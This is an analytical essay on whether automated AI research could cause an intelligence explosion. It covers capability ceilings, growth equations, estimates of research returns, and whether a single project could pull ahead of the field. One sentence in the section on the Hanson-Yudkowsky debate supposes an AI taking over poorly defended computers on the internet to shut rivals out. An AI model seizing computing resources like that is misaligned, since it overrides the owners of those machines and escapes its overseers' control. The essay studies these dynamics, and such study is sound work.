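- **Physical resources.** With the best possible hardware and algorithms, a system would still be limited by the energy and matter within reach. A civilization could expand to other stars, but slowly.
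- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best use of the same computing power.
- **Training data.** The available data leave out much of what people know, especially what they can't easily put into words.
- **The starting system.** The first self-improving AI may have limitations that stall the process before it meets any of the others.

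A ceiling set by one type of chip or algorithm lasts only until someone finds a better type. Chalmers makes a related point about a system that improves itself in small steps. It could get stuck at a design that no small change improves, but it might still escape by identifying a better, quite different design and switching directly to it. Such a ceiling could hold for a long time, but the level at which one approach stops improving is poor evidence of where all improvement stops.

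Thorstad describes a bottleneck that works the same way. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can be cut but the remaining tenth can't, the algorithm can never become more than ten times as fast. Speeding up the improvable parts tenfold makes the whole 5.3 times as fast, and speeding them up a thousandfold makes it 9.9 times as fast. The tenfold ceiling no longer holds if someone finds a way to shorten the remaining tenth.

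A limit on how fast a system can improve does not put a ceiling on its capability. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives upper bounds on the speed of improvement from a computing facility's power supply, cooling and data bandwidth. A strict enough bound rules out a singularity. But a system limited to gaining 5 units a year could still gain 5 units every year, and its capability would then grow without limit.

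### Ceilings that come from a definition

Some arguments for a ceiling start from a definition of intelligence. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter uses a measure from his earlier work with Shane Legg. It scores an agent from 0 to 1 by its expected performance across all possible environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. An agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, so real systems can approach its score but never reach it.

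Hutter illustrates the idea with games. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, a player who always made the best move would be as intelligent as possible, and a faster computer would not improve its play. Chess also has a perfect strategy, searching every line of play to its end, but this takes so much computing that real players can only approach it. Hutter says that, at face value, an upper bound on intelligence makes an explosion impossible.

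But Hutter also shows that the conclusion depends on the scale. Suppose a chess program's intelligence I rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a year. On the scale 1/(1 - I), its intelligence rises from 1 to infinity. Hutter prefers the original scale, on which an extra 0.001 is always a tiny improvement, but he allows that in a society of nearly perfect agents a tiny advantage might decide who survives.

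Which scale is better depends on what it is used for. An AI that gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent, the chance is 37 per cent. That is a gain of only 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it makes the system useful for long research projects. Hutter's bound would support convergence in AI research only if systems near the top of his scale were also close to the limit of their ability to improve AI.

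Jafari and colleagues look for conditions under which capability would go to infinity, but they define capability by how far a system's losses, or error scores, have fallen towards the lowest achievable level. If losses can't fall below that level, capability on this scale has a maximum, whatever the growth equation. For example, a system whose losses are all twice the minimum can gain at most ln 2, or about 0.69 units.

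*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) uses another formal definition to reach a more extreme conclusion, that no machine working alone can design a more intelligent one. There would then be no gains to add up. The argument assumes that the designer knows its machine's code and knows that everything the machine asserts in mathematics is true, so the designer could draw on all the machine's mathematical knowledge. However, developers who train a neural network don't have this kind of knowledge about it, and people with no special talent for Go could build a program that plays it better than anyone. The paper also doesn't rule out an explosion if several designers work together.

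### How far software is from its limits

Hutter considers an explosion implausible if computing power is fixed, even with better algorithms, but he doesn't estimate how much algorithms could improve. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that once AI can fully automate AI research, software could become a further 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient (a millionfold to ten quadrillionfold) before reaching its effective limits.

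That would be 6 to 16 years of progress at the tenfold yearly growth in effective training computation that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that better software alone compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it compresses more than ten.

Growth stops accelerating well before the software reaches its limit. It accelerates only while r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, and r falls as the remaining improvements run out. Once r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but at a falling percentage rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away and that r falls by the same amount with every tenfold improvement, reaching zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after about a 70-fold improvement.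 If it starts at 3, it does so after about a 20-million-fold improvement. Moving the limit out to 22 orders of magnitude raises the 70-fold figure to about 4,600-fold. The starting value of r therefore matters as much as the distance to the limit.

The range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude is mostly informed guesswork. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one of its two authors explained that they had interviewed people about ways software might become more efficient than the human brain, asked how large the gains might be, and had others review the results. He called the estimates especially speculative and agreed that a much wider range would be fair, with more weight on very dramatic explosions. A wider range would also put more weight on small gains. Still, even the low end of the published range is a millionfold gain, compared with the doubling in Walsh's example.

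### A ceiling far above human level

Walsh and Chalmers disagree less about the ceiling than it may seem. Walsh expected in 2016 that AI would surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, though people might have to program much of it themselves. He doubts that growth would be exponential after that. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics limit intelligence. In his reply to commentaries on his article, he defines a singularity as a rapid rise to far above human level, so a system could meet his definition and then level off.

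The height of the ceiling is therefore crucial. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper bound on intelligence. Walsh agrees that there's no reason to place the limit near human level, but sees no more reason to place it far above that level. Hutter doubts that people are already nearly as good as possible at achieving their goals, but says he can't rule it out.

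Physical limits on computing are very distant. Jafari and colleagues cite Landauer's limit, the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. At room temperature, a one-gigawatt facility could erase up to about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second. Even if every arithmetic operation erased 1,000 bits, the facility could perform 35 billion times as many operations a second as the human brain, by the higher of Hutter's estimates for the brain. More computing doesn't guarantee proportionately more intelligence, and other limits would bind long before this one. But a ceiling just above human level would have to come from algorithms, data or the nature of intelligence.

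*Rebooting the Singularity*, which Davidson co-wrote in answer to recent sceptics, separates a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. This limits Thorstad's case, because he argues against sustained growth over many orders of magnitude and grants that diminishing research productivity may not be a great obstacle to a modest advance beyond present knowledge.

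An explosion and a ceiling can also fit into one growth equation. Ord suggests adding a damping term that is negligible at first and dominates later:

dA/dt = f(A) - f(A)^2/K

With f(A) = A^2 and K equal to a million, the ceiling is at A = 1,000. A system that starts at A = 1 would reach a singularity after exactly one year if there were no damping term. With damping, it passes 100 about three and a half days before the one-year mark and 900 about three hours after that mark, then levels off. At A = 100, the damping term slows improvement by only 1 per cent, so researchers who measured progress up to that point would be unlikely to notice the ceiling.

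## Do returns to research exceed the threshold?

Long before software reaches a ceiling, diminishing returns determine whether its progress speeds up or slows down. Most of the 2025 and 2026 work on this question focuses on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times capability doubles when cumulative effort doubles. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates only when r is above 1.

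Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with a toy model. A fixed stock of computers runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two researchers need three months to write the next 6 papers, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 8 months.

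Improvement gets harder in both cases. But the workforce doubles each time, so progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as many papers as the last. In the long run, r is 0.63 if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, 1 if it takes twice as many and 1.7 if it takes 1.5 times as many.

### Deriving the threshold

The same threshold follows from Jones's equation,

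dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1-β)

where λ reflects the gain from extra research effort L, and β how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose that AI systems take over all the research and run on a fixed stock of computing, C. Let A be the efficiency of their software, meaning the amount of research they do per unit of computing. Then

L = CA

and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ-β)

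This is the power law dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 + λ - β. It has a singularity if λ is greater than β. For positive β, that is the same as

r = λ/β > 1

Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. The doubling also makes the next ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ and β are equal, the two effects cancel and growth is steady.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent would be only 1 - β, and the growth rate would fall over time for any positive β. Full automation adds λ to the exponent. The crossover in Bostrom's model adds 1 instead, because his equation leaves out duplicated work.

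The stock of computing affects only the constant k. A company with twice as many computers would progress 2^λ times as fast at any given level of A, but would be on the same side of the threshold. If the stock kept growing, research effort would grow faster than efficiency. The research group Epoch AI therefore calls a fixed stock a conservative assumption in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Whitfill and Wu (2025) write φ for 1 - β in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* The threshold then becomes φ + λ > 1, provided AI labour can readily replace the computing used for experiments.

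When λ = 1, the exponent a in Yudkowsky's reinvestment curve, P = w^a, equals r. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) solves Jones's equation by multiplying both sides by A^(β-1), which turns the left side into the rate of change of A^β/β. Over any period, A^β therefore rises by βδ times the accumulated total of L^λ. With λ = 1, that total is the cumulative work w. Once A is far above its starting level, A^β is nearly proportional to w, so A is nearly proportional to w^(1/β). This gives a = 1/β, which is also the value of r when λ = 1. Yudkowsky's feedback exponent, 2 - 1/a, then equals 1 + λ - β.

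For other values of λ, the feedback exponent is

p = 1 + λ(1 - 1/r)

so r determines which side of 1 the exponent is on, while λ affects how far away it is. With r = 1.4, p is 1.29 if λ is 1 and 1.14 if λ is 0.5.

### A tenfold growth rate in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of central estimates for three fields of AI, so r is about 1.39. Since λ - β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long better software has recently taken to double the efficiency of training.

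The growth rate has risen tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up the times:

4.5 × (1 - 0.76^9)/(1 - 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The infinite series adds up to 4.5/(1 - 0.76), or about 19 months, when the model reaches its singularity. When the growth rate is ten times its starting value, only a tenth of the 19 months remains. Chan and colleagues don't believe growth would become infinite, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

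The table compares their example with steady growth and with a case in which β exceeds λ by 0.2. The first doubling takes 4.5 months in all three cases.

| λ - β | Length of each doubling | First nine doublings | Ninth doubling | Course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 76% of the last | 17 months | 16 days | singularity after 19 months |
| 0 | same as the last | 41 months | 4.5 months | steady growth |
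| -0.2 | 15% longer than the last | 75 months | 14 months | fizzling |

Nine doublings make even the fizzling system 512 times as good in a little over six years. With a faster start, it could get there much sooner. Eth and Davidson consider an r of 0.7 with a first doubling that takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which makes the software about 30 times as good in under a year. They guess that this is similar to the present yearly improvement from software, better hardware and higher spending combined.

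Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, but automation might raise it immediately. Davidson and Houlden suppose that 30 equally capable AI systems replace each human researcher and that each thinks 30 times as fast. They estimate that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. An eightfold jump would leave r unchanged but divide every time in the table by eight, so the singularity would arrive in less than two and a half months instead of 19.

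### How researchers estimate r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of capability by the growth rate of research effort. In Jones's equation, this ratio equals λ/β when growth is steady. For example, if software efficiency doubles every 8 months and research effort every 12, r is 1.5. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough calculations, because it can mislead when growth is not yet steady and λ is small.

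The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers record their tests of proposed changes. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests. They measured progress between 2013 and 2024 by converting each gain in Elo rating into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. They estimated r at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.1. Epoch AI gives this estimate more weight than those for other fields because the data are better, and regards it as weak evidence against an explosion. But chess engines may be a poor guide to general AI research.

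In most other fields, researchers know only the average growth rate of software efficiency over several years. Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference. They began with a wide range of possible values for λ and β, then gave more weight to those that best explained the average growth rate, given how many people had published in the field each year. Their central estimates, as Eth and Davidson report them, were:

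- 1.4 for computer vision
- 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error
- 3.5 for programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true
- 1.1 for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under fixed constraints

None of these estimates was above 1 by a statistically significant margin. Each rests on what Epoch AI describes as a single data point, so nobody can test whether the model fits. Even so, all are far above the roughly 0.3 that Bloom and colleagues found for the US economy as a whole.

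Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the same Bayesian method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured effort by the number of papers listed each year in the research catalogue OpenAlex, and used earlier estimates of software progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists two of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, and Chan and colleagues give intervals for all three fields. The table compares these with the other estimates.

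| Subject | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90% interval) |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90% interval) |
| Reinforcement learning | Ho and Whitfill | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 (90% interval) |
| Chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.5 to 1.1 (95% interval) |
| AI software, fixed hardware | Eth and Davidson | – | 0.5 to 2 (judgement) |
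| AI software, fixed hardware | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 (judgement) |

Only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1, and only just.

Ho and Whitfill also tried to measure effort directly, using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency in language models improved about threefold. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Computing accounted for about two-thirds of research spending, so they give it two-thirds of the weight in research effort. Effort then grows at a rate of about 1.15, and r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. If only staff counted as effort, r would be 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. Whether r exceeds the threshold on these figures therefore depends on whether effort includes computing.

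### Five adjustments from 1.4 to 1.2

Eth and Davidson combined Epoch's estimates with rougher evidence. For example, the efficiency of algorithms in general on large problems improved by a median of 28 per cent a year, while US programming employment and the number of computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent, which would make r about 4. They also argued that the usual data leave out gains in capability and improvements made after a model's main training. Their best guess for r was 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, where researchers would no longer have increasing computing power to help them find better algorithms.

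Davidson and Houlden show each adjustment separately:

- They begin with 1.4, the estimate for training efficiency in computer vision.
- More efficient training also lets developers build more capable models. They judge that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of AI researchers twice, which raises r to 2.8.
- Fine-tuning, better prompts and other improvements after the main training raise it to 4.
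- Computing for experiments would no longer grow, which lowers it to 3.
- Researchers could no longer find easy gains by moving to ever larger machines. OpenAI measured efficiency at a fixed level of image recognition and found that it doubled every 16 months, compared with 9 months in Epoch's data. Multiplying by 9/16 gives 1.7.
- They expect returns to worsen by 2030 as software gets closer to its limits, which leaves 1.2.

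The upward adjustments nearly triple r and the downward ones cut it by about 70 per cent, so the final figure is close to the first. But the final figure depends heavily on individual judgements. It would be 0.6 without the adjustment for capability and 2.1 without the one for larger machines. Davidson and Houlden allow for an error of a factor of three in either direction, which is reasonable given how rough the steps are.

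The capability adjustment matters because the derivation of the threshold assumes that doubling A doubles the research workforce. If doubling A were instead worth m doublings of the workforce, L would be proportional to A^m, and the condition for a singularity would be mr > 1. Davidson and Houlden estimate m at about 2, based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. An m of 2 would lower the threshold for r, as measured by training efficiency, to 0.5, while an m of 0.5 would raise it to 2.

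### Software and computing grew together

All the estimates for AI come from years in which computing power grew very fast, which makes it hard to tell how much progress came from research effort. Some improvements help mainly at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, which brings much larger gains when developers train with a lot of computing power than when they train with little. If growth in computing power made such discoveries possible or more valuable, the estimates overstate how much progress came from research, and r would be lower with fixed hardware.

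Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, which may mean that software progress depends on hardware. The similarity doesn't prove this, because both fields attracted more people and money over the same period. To separate the effect of hardware from the effect of effort, researchers would need data from a period in which effort grew and computing power didn't, and modern AI has had no such period.

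A fixed supply of computing power for experiments could also limit progress directly, no matter how many AI researchers there were. The condition r > 1 leaves out this limit because it treats labour as the only input to research.

### Papers are a poor measure of effort

The number of papers or authors in a field is only a rough guide to how much work goes into improving its software. (Ho and Whitfill say they counted papers, but Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of different authors.) Some papers have nothing to do with efficiency, and much of the work at AI companies never appears in a paper. Ideas also cross between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique for training networks with many layers, but a count of language papers leaves out the computer vision research that largely produced it.

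Defining the field more broadly would not necessarily lower r, because r depends on how fast effort grew, not on how large it was. Ho and Whitfill think that effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. If so, including universities would reduce the measured growth of effort and raise r. But they also mention that ideas from outside the big companies may be less useful, because nobody knows whether they will work at the companies' scale.

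The statistical link between research effort and progress can be weak. Erdil and colleagues suggest a basic check for any measure of effort, which is whether the data reject λ = 0, the hypothesis that effort makes no difference to progress. They found that often no available measure passes. This doesn't mean that research is useless, because effort and software efficiency usually both rise fairly smoothly, so the data contain few of the sudden changes in effort that would reveal its effect.

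Progress is also hard to measure. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. In the naive method, r is proportional to the growth rate of efficiency, so this interval alone makes r uncertain by a factor of almost three. Ho and Whitfill assume that software progress was constant, but they consider the evidence for this quite weak. Models that reason at length before answering may have accelerated progress.

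### Training efficiency and running efficiency

The step L = CA is exact only if A measures how efficiently AI systems run. If each system needs half as much computing, the same computers can run twice as many. But the main estimates for AI measure how efficiently developers can train a system to a given level of performance. The earlier estimates for reinforcement learning measured how much experience a system needed to learn a task.

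More efficient training leads to better AI researchers instead of more of them, unless developers use it to train smaller models that need less compute to run. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. It could be too pessimistic, since a very large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one brilliant researcher. It could also be too optimistic if a model trained twice as efficiently is only slightly better at research. Nobody has measured how r for training compares with r for running.

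### A value of λ that theory rules out

The average λ of 1.40 in Chan and colleagues' example is too high to take literally. It means that twice as many researchers working at the same time would make 2.6 times as much progress. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and Tadepalli's model includes this limit. Erdil and colleagues cite a survey of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort, which would put λ well below 1.

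Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that such values are unrealistic and attribute them to a lack of data. They hope that the ratio λ/β is still reliable even if the separate estimates of λ and β are not. This hope has some basis, since the naive method gives r without giving λ or β. Doubling both would leave the ratio unchanged.

The dates in the example are wrong even if the ratio is right. With r kept at 1.39 and λ reduced to 1, each doubling takes 82 per cent as long as the last, and the singularity comes after about 26 months instead of 19. With λ = 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use, it comes after about 41 months. The example also depends on the errors in λ and β largely cancelling, because if λ fell to 1 while β stayed at 1.01, r would be only 0.99 and growth would very slowly fizzle out.

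The model may also fail at the speeds an explosion would involve. Economists developed it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but automation could multiply research effort many times over within a few years. Even a perfect estimate of past returns might not apply to a workforce that large.

Ho and Whitfill think more statistical work on existing data would add little, and recommend experiments instead. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they improve the software, which would separate the effect of computing from that of research effort. It could also test how often algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The largest tests would cost as much as training a leading model, so few organizations could run them.

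### Which side of 1?

Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that r is probably above 1 for AI and below 1 for chess. If the uncertainty in Ho and Whitfill's figures follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that r is above 1 is about 97 per cent for language models and 76 per cent for computer vision. For Stockfish, an ordinary bell curve gives about 13 per cent. Davidson and Houlden spread their range evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives about 58 per cent.

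The 97 per cent figure is far too high to use as the probability of an explosion. It covers uncertainty within one model and one dataset, but not the possibility that papers measure effort poorly or that past gains depended on growing computing power. Agreement between the estimates adds little confidence, because they share most of their methods and some of their data. Davidson and Houlden, for instance, start from the earlier estimate for computer vision.

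Every range in the table excludes 0.3, the approximate value of r for the US economy, so software research seems to have much better returns than research in general. An r far above 3 also looks unlikely. If labour is the only input that matters, r is somewhat more likely to be above 1 than below it, but the estimates cannot rule out either.

A small error in r near the threshold also wouldn't matter much at first. With λ = 1, the growth rate would fall by about half over a thousandfold improvement in software if r were 0.9, and would nearly double if r were 1.1.

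## Whose effort counts: one project or the whole world

Ho and Whitfill's estimate of about 0.96 for r is based on the effort of one company, OpenAI, but on the progress of language models in general. OpenAI's staff made only part of that progress, and other developers probably used some of OpenAI's advances.

In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, A appears on both sides, so whatever gets better must also do the improving. That could be one AI system that rewrites itself, one company whose models do its research, or the whole AI field. The exponent p may differ between them. The field could have an exponent above 1 while each company's exponent would be below 1 if the others stopped improving. AI capability would then grow explosively without any single project getting far ahead of the others.

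### System, project and world

Bostrom adds up the effort supplied by the system, its project and the rest of the world:

O = O_system + O_project + O_world

O_world counts only the part of everyone else's work that the project can use, such as published research and better chips. A small project can contribute more to improving its own system than the rest of the world does, because most of the world's research has nothing to do with that system. Bostrom's example of a project with an unusually large share of the relevant talent is the Manhattan Project, which gathered many of the world's best physicists at Los Alamos.

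A local explosion, which happens inside a single project while everyone else continues at the old pace, depends on getting well past the crossover, where O_system outweighs the other two terms. Doubling a system's capability raises the total effort behind its improvement by only 10 per cent if the system supplies a tenth of that effort, but by 90 per cent if it supplies nine-tenths. Besides, much of what a project takes from the world is also available to its rivals.

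Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, reasons that most of a system's improvement comes from outside before the crossover, which suggests that the outside world is improving about as fast as the system. Grace adds that a project can grow fast without passing the crossover. A very large project might still get most of its improvements by trading with the rest of society, and rival AI projects, which are part of the rest of the world, may be growing just as quickly.

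A project may need to become far more productive before it drives most of its own progress. In a guest note to Grace's post, Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then it would be doing ten trillion dollars' worth of work, which he calls a modest fraction of total output. He thinks such a jump is conceivable but unlikely.

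Christiano asks what it would take to dominate the world, but a growth equation for AI only requires the project to outweigh everyone else's effort to improve AI. A company that does a tenth of the field's research would match the other nine-tenths if it became nine times as productive. Automation could plausibly bring about that large an increase, provided the company's rivals didn't automate at the same time. The company would still depend on the wider economy for chips and electricity.

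### Hanson: thousands of small insights

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts from late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about local explosions. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools useful for improving one another, and it plans to improve them in secret, round after round, until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

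He argued that loops of this kind are common and usually run out quickly. No more than three in human history have had a large, lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. He had the right technology and a skilled team, and he foresaw the tools years before almost anyone else. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The team's tools don't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubts that a few more key insights would have helped, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

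On this view, the feedback exists but runs through the whole community. Each firm buys most of its inputs from others and copies their successes, so one firm's breakthrough helps the rest advance too. Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if past wins make future wins easier, and it shrinks if firms need one another's products, share technical standards or leak information. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

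Engelbart's failure is weaker evidence about AI than Hanson suggests. People still did the thinking when they used his tools, so in Bostrom's terms O_system stayed close to zero. An AI that does the research itself could have a much stronger feedback loop. The point about small insights doesn't depend on Engelbart, though. Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research, later wrote that he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices (quoted by Grace). The transformer has since made a huge difference, so he was wrong about how much one idea could matter. But he was right that others would soon have it, since researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017 and their competitors built their own models on it.

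### Yudkowsky: insights that stay at home

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on Hanson's list and added several more, including how differently the competitors are built. If an AI finds a better way to organize its own memory, a rival with a different design may have no use for the discovery, even if it learns of it.

It also matters whether competitors want to share at all. Engelbart could show other scientists the mouse because they had similar aims and nobody was racing for a single decisive prize. Yudkowsky expected AI projects with different values to be less open. He also distinguished designs, which many projects can use at once, from computing power, because an AI that took over poorly defended computers on the internet could keep other AIs off them.

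Yudkowsky put the most stress on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its input. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson replied that he saw no greater cumulative advantage in AIs than in human teams with tools.

Bostrom writes that imitation makes it harder for the leader to stay ahead, but that a follower may fall too far behind to use the leader's advances, just as a racing cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front. The leader may also get better at keeping secrets, since an AI has no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire or bribe.

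He adds that a rival might need many months to switch to a better approach even if it watched the leader closely. A reader of Grace's post objected that someone with access to the leader's code could simply run it. Another replied that the code might not suit the follower's computers. But a thief who copied a finished system and had the hardware to run it would erase the lead at once, so security matters as much as research in a race between AI systems.

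### How much sharing holds a leader back

The disagreement comes down to how much each project gains from the others' work. The following model is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from data. Suppose that N projects are nearly level and that each improves at the speed

k × (own capability + s × sum of the others' capabilities)

Here s is the spillover, the fraction of one project's work that also helps another. It ranges from 0, where projects learn nothing from each other, to 1, where all of one project's work also helps the others.

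Let M be the average capability. The others' capabilities add up to NM - A, so a project with capability A follows the equation

dA/dt = k(1 - s)A + ksNM

Subtracting one project's equation from another's cancels the last term, which is the same for every project, so the difference between any two projects grows at the rate k(1 - s). Averaging the equation over all the projects shows that the average, M, grows at the faster rate k(1 - s + sN). The difference as a fraction of M therefore shrinks at the rate ksN.

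With five projects, s = 0.2 and k = 1 per year, the average grows sixfold in a year and the difference between two projects grows 2.2-fold. The relative gap falls to 37 per cent of its starting value, so a 10 per cent lead shrinks to less than 4 per cent.

Each of these five projects supplies about 56 per cent of the effort behind its own improvement. If AI systems do all the work inside the projects, all five are past Bostrom's crossover, yet the leader still loses its lead. Passing the crossover is therefore not enough for a local explosion.

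Without sharing, a 10 per cent lead stays at 10 per cent for ever if p = 1. Suppose instead that p = 2, k is again 1 per year, and the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1. The leader reaches its singularity after 10.9 months, when the follower has grown only elevenfold, so the lead becomes infinite.

| Follower's capability | Leader's capability | Leader divided by follower |
|---|---|---|
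| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 110 | 11 |
| 11 | infinite | infinite |

But the follower started 33 days behind the leader, and it reaches its own singularity only 33 days after the leader does. Two projects that obey the same equation and share nothing always stay the same time apart, because the follower retraces the leader's path. Whether a 33-day lead matters depends on what the leader can do in that time.

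With some sharing and an exponent above 1, the two effects compete. Suppose each project improves at k times the same bracket raised to the power p. With five projects and s = 0.2, a project that is 1 per cent ahead of the others has only 0.44 per cent more effort behind it, because it receives nearly the same spillover as they do. With p = 2 it improves 0.89 per cent faster than they do. To keep a 1 per cent lead it would have to improve 1 per cent faster, so its lead shrinks. In general, a small lead shrinks if

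s > (p - 1)/(N + p - 1)

The table gives this threshold.

| Exponent p | 2 projects | 5 projects | 20 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 9% | 4% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 33% | 17% | 5% |

In a large community like Hanson's, a much smaller leak is enough to stop a lead from growing. With 20 equal projects, 5 per cent is enough even if p is 2, whereas with two projects it takes a third. Below that threshold the lead grows towards a limit. For two projects with p = 2 and a leak of s = 0.2, the leader's capability rises towards 14 times the follower's, and both reach the singularity on the same date. With s = 0.1, it rises towards 79 times.

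The exponent also depends on whether we measure one project or the whole field. Take five equal projects with s = 0.2 and p = 1.5. If one project alone becomes 1 per cent more capable, it improves only 0.83 per cent faster, so its own exponent at that point is 0.83. If all five become 1 per cent more capable, they all improve 1.5 per cent faster. A researcher who studied a single company could therefore conclude that growth will be slower than exponential when the whole field is heading for a singularity.

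The model treats s as fixed. If Bostrom's cyclist analogy holds, s falls as the gap widens, and a leader who gets far enough ahead by luck could stay ahead.

### How far behind are the followers?

Open-weight models give the best public evidence on leads. Their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers set by training, so anyone with suitable computers can run the models. Researchers measure how far these models lag by finding when the best closed model first reached the same score. Measuring the lag in months is useful because the result doesn't depend on the scale of the score. For example, a model that matches the best model from four months ago in Elo also matches it in playing strength.

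*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far downloadable models lag behind the best publicly available closed models, covering releases since May 2024. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when it came out on 4 November and grew by a day every day after that. Earlier flagship models show no clear trend in their lag at release, which was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

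Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Its earlier estimate was three months.

In cybersecurity the lag seems to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with closed models on a cybersecurity version of the index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and put it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open models it had tested before.

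The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months where the questions are public, but by eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can tune their models to public questions, deliberately or not, so public tests probably understate the lag.

### What a steady lag says about sharing

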